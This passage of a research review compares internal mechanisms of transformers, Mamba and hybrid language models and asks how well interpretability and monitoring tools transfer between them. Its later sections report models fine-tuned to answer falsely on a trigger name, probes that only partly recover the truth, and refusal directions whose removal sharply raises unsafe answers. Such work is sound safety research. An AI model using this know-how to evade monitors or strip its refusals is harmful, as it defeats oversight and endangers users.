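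Endy and colleagues also sorted Mamba's channels by how quickly their memory fades. Cutting the slowest-fading third of the channels had almost the same effect as cutting all of them, while cutting the fastest-fading third had almost no effect. An analyst tracing how facts move through the model could therefore start with the slowest-fading channels.

### Resolving names

In the indirect object identification task, a model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers worked out an early and much-studied circuit for this task in the small transformer GPT-2. The circuit's name-mover heads attend from the final "to" back to the names and copy "Mary" forward, as *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes. Other heads suppress "John", the name that occurs twice. GPT-2 got only 79.7 percent of the prompts right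 in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for a corresponding circuit in a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. They used texts with three names. In one, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and the next sentence begins "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to", so the correct next word is "Lucas". The model completed about 96 percent of the texts correctly.

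The researchers mainly replaced activations with ones from a sentence in which a name had changed. The results suggested that layer 39 was important, since replacing the input to this layer or to layer 0 had the largest effects. The researchers then stopped all layers from moving task information between tokens and restored this ability one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90 percent. Layers 39 and 15 were in every set of layers found this way, but layer 0 was in only 18 percent, so layer 0 seems to work mostly on each token separately.

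In layer 39, the convolution moves each name one token forward before the state update. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso showed this by patching the parts of the convolution separately and finding that only the part that reads the previous token mattered, at the position just after each name. In "Isaac, Lucas and Lauren", the layer therefore writes "Isaac" into its state at the comma.

The researchers used this knowledge to control the output. For each name, they averaged the inputs to the state update at the position after the name. They then subtracted one name's average and added another's, which changed the model's answer as intended more than 95 percent of the time. An average from any of the first three name positions worked in the other two, but worked much less well in the fourth and fifth, where names occur for the second time. Some earlier layer must have marked these names as repeats,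 because the convolution in layer 39 reaches back only two tokens, which is not far enough to include the first occurrence.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also adapted an automatic method, edge attribution patching. In a network where every layer can read every earlier layer's output, 48 layers plus an input and an output have 1,225 connections, or edges. Testing them one by one is slow, so the method estimates all the effects from gradients:

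effect of edge i → j ≈ (changed outputᵢ − original outputᵢ) · (gradient of the score at the input of j)

If changing the sentence moves one number in layer i's output by 0.2, and the gradient for that number is 3, that number contributes 0.6 to the estimate. The method ranks the edges and keeps the smallest set that reaches a target of 85 percent accuracy. After further pruning with a slower method that tests each edge directly, the remaining circuit scored 88 percent on new sentences. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also computed a separate estimate for each token position. When they removed layer 39's connections at every position except the last, accuracy fell only from 85.2 to 83.8 percent, so this layer sends its result almost entirely to the final token.

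These tests show that the methods work on Mamba, but not that Mamba uses the same algorithm as GPT-2. Both models bring the names together at the final token and distinguish repeated names. However, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not work out how Mamba marks the repeated names or how its later layers turn layer 39's output into an answer. They also found no counterpart to the GPT-2 heads that suppress the repeated name.

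Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, found the same shift in a smaller Mamba model with 130 million parameters and named it the off-by-one motif. Neither team knows why it develops. The shift also affects how to interpret the knockout results for facts. If the convolution moves the end of a subject's name forward by one token, some information about the subject enters the state at the first word of the relation. Cutting off the relation tokens would then remove that information too, which could account for some of Mamba's dependence on relation tokens in later layers.

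### Repeating a pattern

The induction circuit in transformers uses one attention head to record which token came before each token, and a later head to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, tested whether other architectures learn the same procedure. They trained small models from scratch on sequences of key-value pairs that end by repeating one of the keys. For example, "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" should be followed by "3", the value paired with C. The actual sequences had 32 pairs, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens.

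To find out where a model stores the pairing of "C" with "3", they changed the first "C" to another token, so that the model could no longer answer. They then restored the original activation at one position in the input to the second layer. If the first layer has attached the key to its value, as in a transformer, restoring the activation at "3" should recover the answer. If the first layer has already done the whole lookup, restoring the activation at the final "C" should recover it instead.

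The table gives the average probability of the correct answer, in percent, for the largest models. Based is a model that alternates short convolutions with linear attention.

| Model | Original text | Key changed | Restored at the value | Restored at the final query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
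| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

Arora and colleagues found the same two steps inside Mamba's layers, even though these numbers alone suggest that Mamba and DeltaNet have no induction circuit, since their first layer does everything. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some degree, the first layer's convolution carried the key to the position of the next key. In the example, the information that the first "C" preceded "3" arrives at "F", and the layer writes it into the state there. The state update then retrieves it when the final "C" appears. Mamba failed to learn the task when the researchers removed the convolution or shortened it so that it could read only the current token.

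These models were tiny and trained only on artificial sequences, but Wang and colleagues found nearly the same circuit in Mamba-130m, which was trained on ordinary text. They used random sequences of the form A B … A, where the model should predict B, and a version of activation patching that lets a change spread only along chosen paths. They measured the effect on B's logit, the model's raw score for B before it converts scores into probabilities.

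Replacing the state of layer 17 just before the second A lowered the logit by 8.1 to 10.2, depending on the distance between the two As. Replacing the state of any other layer lowered it by no more than about 2.2. Within layer 17, the effect came from what the layer wrote at the token after B, where a replacement lowered the logit by 9.1 to 16.8. Replacements at A, B and the two tokens following that one hardly changed it. The convolution in this layer had combined A and B before the state update stored them. Intervening here breaks the circuit, but there may be other places where an intervention would break it, as *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) warns for a different behaviour in Mamba-2.

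An architecture can also learn more than one solution. Arora and colleagues designed a harder task in which a key and its value need not be adjacent, as in "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by". Mamba learned this task even without its convolution, scoring 93.4 percent. Without the convolution, restoring the activation at the value recovered most of the performance, so the model had learned a two-layer circuit like a transformer's. With the convolution, Mamba again did the lookup in one layer.

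### Gathering and aggregating

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, studied much larger models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. To answer "B", a model has to know the right answer and find the letter next to it. They found that a few heads find the letter in two stages. A gather head collects the information in each option into that option's last token, usually the line break. At the end of the prompt, an aggregate head in a later layer then compares these summaries and retrieves the right letter.

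They first removed as many of the last layers of the transformer Llama-3.1-8B as they could without hurting its MMLU score. They then kept only one head in each of the last two remaining layers, and the model still scored 66.3 percent. Without the gather head it scored 24.4 percent, and without the aggregate head 25.6 percent, both about what guessing would give. Scores on other knowledge tests, which do not require finding a letter, stayed at about 39 percent throughout. The two heads therefore seem to find the letter of the answer rather than supply the knowledge.

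The same two stages appeared in two state-space models, Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B, which uses Mamba-2 layers. Bick and colleagues restricted the remaining heads to gathering within each option or reading the summaries, and reported no loss of accuracy. But the state-space models needed more heads for the second stage. Llama reached 98 percent of its reduced model's score with one aggregate head, while Llamba needed two to reach 95 percent and Falcon-Mamba needed four to reach 86 percent. The state-space models' unrolled tables were also smoother, with some weight spread onto neighbouring tokens. In hybrids, the attention layers perform the aggregating step.

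Llamba is weak evidence that the two families develop this mechanism independently, because its developers trained it to imitate Llama-3.1-8B. Its gather and aggregate heads are in the same layers as Llama's, 16 and 17. Falcon-Mamba, whose gather and aggregate heads are in layers 35 and 36 of 64, is more informative.

Bick and colleagues say their result conflicts with the claim by Arora and colleagues that most state-space models retrieve directly instead of using induction. They attribute the difference to Arora's shallow models and artificial tasks. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found the convolution circuit in a model trained on ordinary text.

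The two accounts fit together better if we compare their steps rather than their number of layers. In both, the model first gathers related tokens in one place and later looks up the result. Mamba's convolution covers four tokens, enough to join a key to the value beside it, so one layer can do both steps. A multiple-choice option is usually longer, and even "A. WPA" with its line break can take five tokens. The model therefore needs a mechanism with a longer reach to gather the option, and the lookup has to happen in a later layer. No study has tested this explanation directly by varying the length of the options. Arora's harder task also counts somewhat against it, since Mamba still used one layer there even though keys and values could be far apart.

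### Comparing learned features

Two models could use similar steps but represent different things, or the reverse. To compare what models represent, Wang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of Mamba-130m and of Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same data. They recorded how strongly each feature responded to each of a million tokens. For every Pythia feature, they then searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature with the most similar responses:

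similarity of Pythia feature i = the highest correlation between i and any Mamba feature j

A correlation of 1 means that two features rise and fall together perfectly. Choosing the best match from hundreds of thousands of features inflates the score, so the researchers ran controls. When they replaced Mamba's features with random ones of the same sparsity, the average had less than a 1 percent chance of exceeding 0.196. To measure how much features differ even when the architecture stays the same, they also compared Pythia with a second Pythia from a separate training run, and two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia.

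| Average similarity | Small models | 2.8-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.681 | 0.792 |
| Pythia and another Pythia | 0.725 | 0.847 |
| Two autoencoders on the same Pythia | 0.806 | 0.878 |

In the small models, changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.044 compared with a second training run. For more than 60 percent of features, the difference was below 0.05 in either direction. Matching features also tended to occur at the same relative depth. But the similarity may not extend equally to all recurrent designs. The average was 0.61 when the researchers searched for Pythia's features in RWKV, another recurrent model, and 0.49 when they searched for RWKV's features in Pythia.

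The best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single word or punctuation mark. Features for more abstract themes usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues point out that two features can share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples, so a middling score may reflect either a real difference or a weakness of the measure. They therefore could not identify any feature that only one architecture has. This limits the result's relevance to monitoring, because features for deception or harmful intent would probably be abstract.

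A newer study makes a stronger claim on weaker evidence. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, compared one middle layer of Mamba-130m with one of Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They ignored how strongly features respond and measured only whether they are active:

overlap = (tokens where both features are active) / (tokens where at least one is active)

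They report that 99.98 percent of Mamba's 12,288 features align with a Pythia feature. But they counted any overlap above 0.35 as alignment, and they chose that threshold after seeing the data. The highest overlap for any feature was only 0.41. If two features are active equally often, an overlap of 0.41 means that about 42 percent of the times one is active, the other is not.

They also did not measure how much overlap would occur by chance. Two unrelated features that are each active on 52 percent of tokens would have an overlap of 0.35. Sparse features should be active far less often, but only a baseline could rule out chance overlap. Chance matches were also more likely because each Mamba feature could be matched to any of the 32,768 features in Pythia's autoencoder.

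The study's most interesting example is a Mamba feature that responded to slashes in web addresses, hyphens, capital letters in foreign words and timestamps in tables. Its closest match in Pythia responded only to the timestamps. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's limited memory forces it to combine unrelated details, but they acknowledge that the smaller autoencoder could produce the same effect.

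Models with similar features may still use them differently. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba and transformer circuits score 0.78 for similarity of activations but only 0.23 for similarity of function. These scores can't be compared with the correlations above because they use different measures.

### How far the match extends

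State-space models and transformers carry out a task in the same steps. Both recognise a subject before they retrieve a fact about it, and both join related tokens before they look one of them up. This is good evidence that an analyst studying a state-space model can start with a hypothesis from transformers. The evidence is strongest for induction, where two teams found the same steps using different methods and models, and weakest for name resolution, where half of Mamba's circuit is still unknown.

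The components and token positions of a transformer circuit do not reliably carry over to a state-space model. A convolution can perform the function of an attention head, and the information may enter the state one token later than expected. In Arora's experiment, restoring Mamba's activation only at the value, where a transformer stores the pairing, raised the probability of the correct answer from 4.9 to just 5.4 percent. Restoring it at the query returned the probability to its original 90.3 percent. An analyst who tested only the value might have concluded that Mamba had no such circuit. A monitor that reads a fixed position inside a layer could miss its target in the same way.

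The models in these studies are also much smaller than those in use. The detailed circuits come from Mamba models with 130 and 370 million parameters, and the largest state-space models tested have 7 or 8 billion. IT Home reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion, about 350 times as many as Llamba-8B and more than 20,000 times as many as Mamba-130m. The recurrent layers in Kimi K3.1 Pro also use an update rule derived from the delta rule, and the only delta-rule model in these comparisons is Arora's tiny DeltaNet.

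## How do hybrid models divide work between recurrent and attention layers?

The recurrent and attention layers in a hybrid model can handle different parts of a task. Early studies attributed a hybrid's ability to find information in a prompt almost entirely to attention. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) hid a fact in a long text and switched off attention heads in three hybrids. With every head off, no model found the fact, even when the prompt included the text and question twice. About 15 percent of the heads were enough for near-perfect retrieval. They concluded that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval.

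An attention head finds an entry by matching a query against stored keys. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) found in *Who Asks, Who Answers* that recurrent layers do much of the work of building that query.

### Two ways to test a block

Zeng and colleagues gave models a dictionary of eight key-value pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. They supplied the start of the answer, so the model only had to predict the value as its next token. They mainly studied Qwen3.5, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and IBM's Granite 4.0, which uses Mamba-2. In Qwen3.5-9B, three recurrent layers precede each attention layer, and the researchers treated each group of three as one block.

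They first cut the model off after each layer in turn and checked whether the layers they kept favoured the right value. The score stayed at chance until they kept layer 19 (counting from 0), an attention layer they call the reader.

They then tested the recurrent blocks in two ways. In removal, they set the output of a block's recurrent layers to zero at every token but kept the MLPs, to see whether the model needed that output. In transplanting, a form of activation patching, they used two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, such as one about "banana" and one about "ginger". They copied the block's output at the last token of the banana prompt into the ginger prompt. If the model then gave the value for "banana", that output was enough to determine which entry it looked up.

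### The Encode–Address circuit

The circuit starts in layers 0 to 2, called the Encode block, which preserves the identity of each token. Removing the whole block lowers accuracy from 100 percent to 1 percent, and removing layer 0 alone lowers it to 5 percent. Transplanting the block's output at the last token has no effect, so the block does not select the entry.

The Encode block's part in the dictionary task is simple. When the researchers replaced it with a single linear map, applied to each token separately, accuracy stayed at 100 percent. But perplexity on ordinary text, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, rose from 10.6 to 44.7, so the block also does work that the task does not test.

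Layers 16 to 18, just before the reader, form the Address block. Transplanting this block's output redirected the answer in 97 to 99 percent of cases, depending on prompt format, while transplanting any other block's output had no effect. To check whether the block sets the reader's query or the dictionary's keys, the researchers combined queries and keys from runs with and without it. The reader picked the right entry only about half the time when the query came from the run without the block, but every time when only the keys came from that run. The Address block therefore mainly determines the query, which the reader uses to find the entry and retrieve its value.

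The information about which entry to look up is already in the block's recurrent state before the last token. Copying this state from one prompt to the other at the second-to-last token changed the answer in 99 percent of cases. Copying the block's input at the last token instead had no effect.

With the Address block removed, Qwen3.5-9B still answered every question correctly in the main format, although the reader's attention to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06. Two later attention layers recovered the answer, using a weaker signal from the recurrent blocks in between. When the Address block is present, its stronger signal overrides the weaker one. An auditor who judged components only by how much accuracy falls without them would therefore wrongly dismiss the Address block, even though its output can decide the answer.

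An audit of only the attention heads would miss the recurrent layers' role in selecting information. Suppose a hybrid assistant copies a password from a long document. The attention weights could show which head read the password, but not why the head attended to it, because the recurrent layers had already determined what to retrieve.

### Moving the Address block between model families

Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 use different recurrent layers and were trained independently. Even so, when Zeng and colleagues replaced Granite's Address block with Qwen's, accuracy recovered to 92 percent in a pair of small models and 94 percent in a larger pair.

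The two models represent information in different vectors, so the researchers fitted linear maps to translate between them. They used ridge regression on paired activations from the two models. If xᵢ is a vector from one model and yᵢ is the matching vector from the other, ridge regression finds the matrix W that minimises:

Σᵢ ‖W xᵢ − yᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term measures the translation error, and the second penalizes large entries in W. The researchers left both models' weights unchanged but fitted these maps to data, so the result does not mean that one model's block works in another without adjustment.

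The table shows accuracy in percent after the researchers removed the receiving model's entire Address block, including its MLPs. The two middle columns show tests of whether a linear map or the donor's MLPs could explain the recovery.

| Donor and receiving model | Nothing in its place | Linear map only | Donor block with recurrent output zeroed | Full donor block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B to Granite 4.0 1B | 1 | 24 | 28 | 92 |
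| Granite 4.0 1B to Qwen3.5-0.8B | 30 | 28 | 28 | 95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B to Granite 4.0 7B | 0 | 14 | 18 | 94 |
| Granite 4.0 7B to Qwen3.5-9B | 35 | 30 | 21 | 46 |

In the first three rows, only the full donor block restored accuracy, so the block's recurrent computation must be mainly responsible for the recovery. This is evidence that Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 layers can perform the same function, at least on this task.

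The result in the last row is much weaker. The researchers cut Qwen3.5-9B off after the reader so that later layers could not recover the answer, and the intact model scored 75 percent under this condition. Granite 4.0 7B also splits the work between two Address blocks with an attention layer between them, and the transplant left out that layer.

### How the circuit changes in larger models

Zeng and colleagues repeated the tests on six Qwen3.5 models. The figures are percentages. For models with several Address blocks, they come from removing or transplanting all those blocks together.

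| Model | Address blocks | Accuracy after removal | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1 | 6 | 99 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1 | 41 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 94 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 92 | 98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 | 100 | 98 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 | 34 | 75 |

The 9B model averaged 92 percent accuracy over three prompt formats but scored 76 percent in the one that put each value before its key.

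In the four smaller models, one Address block guides three readers, because the first reader influences the later ones. In the two largest models, different blocks guide different readers. Removing these blocks hurt the 35B model badly and the 27B model not at all, so size alone does not determine how much a model depends on them. The 35B model is a mixture of experts, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, but the researchers did not test whether this explains the difference.

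The 27B model would be particularly easy to misjudge. Removing all five Address blocks leaves its accuracy at 100 percent, and transplanting any one of them does not redirect the answer. Only transplanting them together reveals what they do. Testing single layers can mislead in the same way, since transplanting one layer of the 9B model's Address block never changed the answer. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (Lan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns against scoring layers one at a time when converting transformers into hybrids, because a layer's importance depends on which other layers keep full attention.

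### Other evidence on the division of work

In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) found a similar division in a harder task. They used stories in which, for example, a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden. To say where the ball is, a model must first identify its owner, whom the question does not mention. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from one story into another, where Alice was somewhere else. The model should then give Alice's original location if the copied vector contained a finished answer, or her location in the second story if it contained her name as a search key.

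In all twelve models, the key had its strongest effect just before the layer that did most of the lookup, and a weaker effect after it. In the hybrid Nemotron-H, attention did 95 percent of the work of turning the key into an answer, although only 4 of the 28 layers that move information between tokens use attention. Swapping the outputs of selected recurrent layers moved part of the lookup to a different person in all four hybrids tested this way. According to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), combining the two kinds of layer also lets a model express some tasks that neither transformers nor purely recurrent models can, under standard assumptions in complexity theory. One such task is updating a set of pointers and then using them to look up stored bits.

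Kale and colleagues also found some retrieval after the last attention layer. They swapped two people's locations in the memory of the recurrent layers that follow it. In four of seven hybrids, this multiplied the odds of the swapped location by 1.3 to 2.7, usually without changing the model's first choice. Michalak and Abreu's conclusion therefore does not hold for all hybrids. The two findings do not directly conflict, because RecurrentGemma-9B, which both teams tested, was one of the three hybrids that showed no effect.

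An auditor cannot tell from a model's family whether the model has this second route. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 has the route, but the 12-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA derived it from does not. Kimi K3 cannot have the route because its last two layers both use attention.

Recurrent layers can also matter for retrieval in hybrids built to leave it to attention. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) converted a small Llama transformer into a hybrid, keeping only the attention heads most important for gather-and-aggregate retrieval. With 10 of the 512 attention heads, the hybrid reached 95 percent of the original's average score on retrieval-heavy tests. In a version that kept 20 attention heads, 5 of the 492 recurrent heads were still crucial for looking up values.

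Studies that remove every layer of one type are harder to interpret. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed all 18 recurrent layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, and perplexity rose about 35,200-fold. Removing the 6 attention layers raised it 82-fold. These results don't establish that recurrent layers matter far more for ordinary text, because the first test removed three times as many layers, and both tests removed the layers along with their MLPs. Removing 18 layers at random did even more damage on average.

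Layer 0, which is recurrent, is also very important. When Borobia and colleagues removed 6 random layers, perplexity reached 204,370 in the one trial where layer 0 was among those removed, and averaged only 350 in the others. This fits the finding that the Encode block is essential. In *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025) likewise found that removing the first block of hybrids they had trained from scratch cut recall by up to 90 percent.

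A less disruptive test keeps every layer running but limits how information from a document can reach the question. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (Lee, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B scored 30.2 percent accuracy when information could travel through both attention and the recurrent state, 20.2 percent with attention alone and 5.1 percent with the recurrent state alone. The recurrent route mattered more when a question required several pieces of evidence. These results are compatible with the Address block, because the recurrent layers could still process the question and build a query from it in the attention-only condition.

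Training can also change how much a hybrid relies on each type of layer. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rose to 25.0 percent with attention alone but stayed at 5.0 percent with the recurrent state alone. Hybrids converted from transformers can learn to ignore their linear-attention layers, and according to *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods* (2025), this can go unnoticed in overall benchmark scores.

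### From retrieval to safety behaviour

The Encode–Address circuit looks up a word in a list, which is not a safety behaviour, so it does not show where a model decides to refuse a request or follow a safety instruction. In the closest evidence on following instructions, the recurrent state plays a larger role. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, let models read a context and then deleted either the stored keys and values or the recurrent state before asking the question.

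Qwen3.5-4B looked up a value 89 percent of the time with only the keys and values, but it followed an instruction to answer in a certain language only 1 percent of the time. With only the recurrent state, it followed the instruction 70 percent of the time and never found the value. The larger Qwen3.5-9B could usually name the required language from its keys and values alone, but rarely answered in that language. A monitor could therefore show that a model can recall an instruction without showing whether the model will follow it.

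Deleting a memory puts the model in an unnatural state, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the keys and values from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99 percent of cases, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B took the value from the first context and the language from the second. Kimi Linear, which uses the same type of recurrent layer as Kimi K3, gave nearly the same result. In the 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Falcon-H1, however, the keys and values preserved an assigned persona somewhat better than the recurrent state did.

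These tests can also fail without warning. Much of the public software for hybrids ignores a restored recurrent state when it processes several tokens at once, which makes the state look useless. In one model, restoring the state did not change the output until the researchers entered the question one token at a time. They recommend checking for this problem before recording any result.

Other behaviours may depend more on attention. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, studied how two small hybrids, Hymba and Zamba2, infer a task from examples in the prompt. They found the heads that carry task information mainly in the attention layers. Refusal appears to depend more on the Mamba layers in a larger Zamba2 model. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that removing a refusal direction in that model had a stronger effect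 at the Mamba write site than at the attention site.

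## Which monitoring tools work without a known circuit?

A developer can build a monitor for a behaviour without knowing which components produce it. Probes and steering directions only need a model's activations and some labelled examples. Output lenses, which turn a middle layer's vector into a guess at the next token, don't even need the labels. If h is the vector at a chosen layer and token, then:

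probe score = w · h + b

steering direction = (average h on harmful prompts) − (average h on harmless prompts)

Training finds the weights w and the constant b from the labels. Researchers can also apply both formulas to recurrent models, but only experiments can show whether they work as well there.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a theoretical reason to expect linear probes to carry over between architectures. They prove that if two models of any architecture give the same score to every possible next token on every input, then under standard conditions their final-layer vectors h and h′ satisfy h′ = Mh + c, where M is an invertible matrix and c a fixed vector. Every linear probe on one model then has an exact counterpart on the other. For instance, if M doubles every vector and c is zero, halving the probe's weights gives the same scores. The proof covers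 only the final layer, whereas monitors often read middle layers. Real models also never match exactly, although a weaker version of the result holds when their outputs are close. Lee and Kondor moved safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without any labelled examples from Mistral, but both models are transformers.

### First tests on Mamba and RWKV

*Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2025; preprint 2024) was the first broad test on recurrent language models. It applied three methods from transformer research to Mamba and RWKV, but did not test any circuit methods.

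The steering experiments used multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and survival instinct. Each steering vector was the average residual stream at the answer letter over answers that showed the behaviour, minus the average over answers that did not. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model, and by at most 0.2 in BTLM, a transformer of similar size pretrained on the same data. It had little or no effect on sycophancy and refusal in either model. In a 7-billion-parameter RWKV model, the effects were smaller than in Llama 2 but more consistent.

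Paulo and colleagues also steered the recurrent state in both Mamba and RWKV, using the same subtraction on states instead of residual vectors. Steering the state and the residual stream together usually had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but less than the sum of the two, likely in part because a change to the residual stream already alters the state in later steps. Steering the state also requires fewer interventions. Residual steering adds a vector at every generated token, but a single change to RWKV's state just before its answer made it tell a story in French instead of English.

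The second method was the tuned lens. The simpler logit lens takes a middle layer's vector and treats it as if it were the final one:

logit lens: token scores = U · normalise(h)

tuned lens: token scores = U · normalise(Aₗh + bₗ)

U is the matrix that converts the model's final vector into token scores. The tuned lens learns a correction, Aₗ and bₗ, for each layer l. As in transformers, it predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved with depth. But in Mamba's earliest layers, both lenses returned the input token instead of predicting the next one. Mamba also uses U to turn input tokens into vectors, so an early vector that has barely changed decodes to the token the model has just read. An analyst could mistake this for a prediction that the token will repeat.

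The third test is the closest to a safety monitor. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to give false answers when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and true answers when it contained "Alice". They trained probes to find the correct answer on easy "Alice" questions, then tested them on hard "Bob" questions, where the model's own answers were unreliable. A logistic regression probe had an average AUROC of 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on BTLM. A detector for unusual activations, which had to tell hard "Bob" questions from hard "Alice" ones, scored 0.79 on Mamba and 0.84 on BTLM. Probes could therefore partly recover the correct answer in both architectures, but not reliably enough for a monitor to depend on them alone.

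### Steering without behaviour labels

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Vamshi Sunku Mohan and colleagues steered state-space models without needing examples of a behaviour. They looked for a layer in Mamba-130m that seemed to force varied information through few parameters, and chose layer 20. They removed parts of its activations one at a time to see which ones mattered for predicting the next token, then multiplied the 435 most important parts by 5 and another 155 by 2. Across seven state-space models, this approach improved scores on six benchmarks by 8.27 percent on average.

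This is weak evidence for safety monitoring, because the method is designed to improve general performance and gives no control over a chosen behaviour. The intervention is also broad, amplifying 590 of the layer's 768 parts. Some of the results are hard to reconcile. Mohan and colleagues report a 17.5 percent gain for Mamba on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but in their comparison of layers, accuracy on the same test is 72.5 percent both with and without steering at layer 20.

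### Finding refusal in five models

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, by Preethi Carmel Bosco and Gopalakrishnan Srinivasan, is the most detailed study of a safety behaviour in recurrent models. Bosco and Srinivasan asked whether models with different architectures represent refusal in the same way. Their five main models are two transformers (Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), a state-space model (Falcon-Mamba-7B), a model with another kind of recurrence (RWKV-6) and a hybrid (Zamba2-7B).

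A probe can appear to detect harm when it has only learned that harmful prompts tend to use certain words or sentence forms. To rule this out, Bosco and Srinivasan built pairs of harmful and harmless prompts from the same templates, with actions of matching length. A probe that used only surface features scored an AUROC of 0.54 on these pairs, close to chance. Probes on Falcon-Mamba's activations scored 0.99 at the block output (the layer's write site), 0.95 at the step size Δ, 0.79 at the coefficients that control how input enters the state (B), and 0.78 at those that control how the layer reads it out (C). The result for Δ is unexpected because transformers have no equivalent of it. However, fixing Δ at a constant barely changed how often the model refused, so a signal that a probe can read is not necessarily one the model uses.

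The next test was whether a probe trained on a transformer would work on Falcon-Mamba. Bosco and Srinivasan gave both models the same prompts and looked for the rotation R that best aligned their activations:

minimise ‖R Xₛ − Xₜ‖², where RᵀR = I

Xₛ holds the transformer's activations and Xₜ holds Falcon-Mamba's, with one column per prompt. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it cannot stretch or reshape a set of vectors. After rotation, the transformer's probe reached an AUROC of 1.00 on the matched prompts, the same as a probe trained on Falcon-Mamba itself. When the researchers fitted the rotation on pairs of activations from different prompts, the AUROC fell to 0.33.

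These scores alone do not prove that the two models share a representation, because a rotation can align any one direction with any other, and the prompts used for fitting included both harmful and harmless ones. Shuffling the pairs also removes the information about which prompts are harmful, so a stricter control would shuffle prompts only within each group. The researchers rescaled each entry of the activations before fitting. Without this step, the rotation aligned the refusal directions poorly, and removing the resulting direction had little effect.

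A test on unfamiliar kinds of harm is more convincing. Bosco and Srinivasan left out one category of prompts at a time, such as privacy or discrimination, when they fitted both the probe and the rotation. Falcon-Mamba's own probe was worst on discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.78, and the transferred probe fell to 0.75 on the same category. Across the eight categories, the two probes' scores correlated at 0.99. If the rotation had matched only a single harm direction, there would be no obvious reason for the transferred probe to score lower on the same categories.

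### Switching refusal off

To test whether the transferred direction affects behaviour, the researchers removed it from the model's activations, which should switch refusal off. They measured how often the model gave an unsafe answer to a harmful request. As a control, they removed a random direction passed through the same map. All figures are percentages.

| Model and site | Source of the direction | Before removal | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
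|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, block output | Llama | 10.5 | 44.0 | 9.0 |
| Falcon-Mamba, block output | Mistral | 10.5 | 45.0 | 9.5 |
| RWKV-6, recurrent output | Llama | 3.0 | 54.7 | 32.3 |
| Zamba2, Mamba output | Llama | 8.9 | 93.3 | 22.8 |
| Zamba2, attention output | Llama | 8.9 | 16.7 | 8.9 |

On Falcon-Mamba, removing the transferred direction worked about as well as removing the model's own refusal direction, which raised unsafe answers to 41.5 percent. The evidence from RWKV-6 is weaker. Even removing a random direction made that model answer about a third of harmful requests, so much of the effect may come from general disruption. Bosco and Srinivasan also had only one safety-trained version each of RWKV-6 and Zamba2.

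### Why the write site matters

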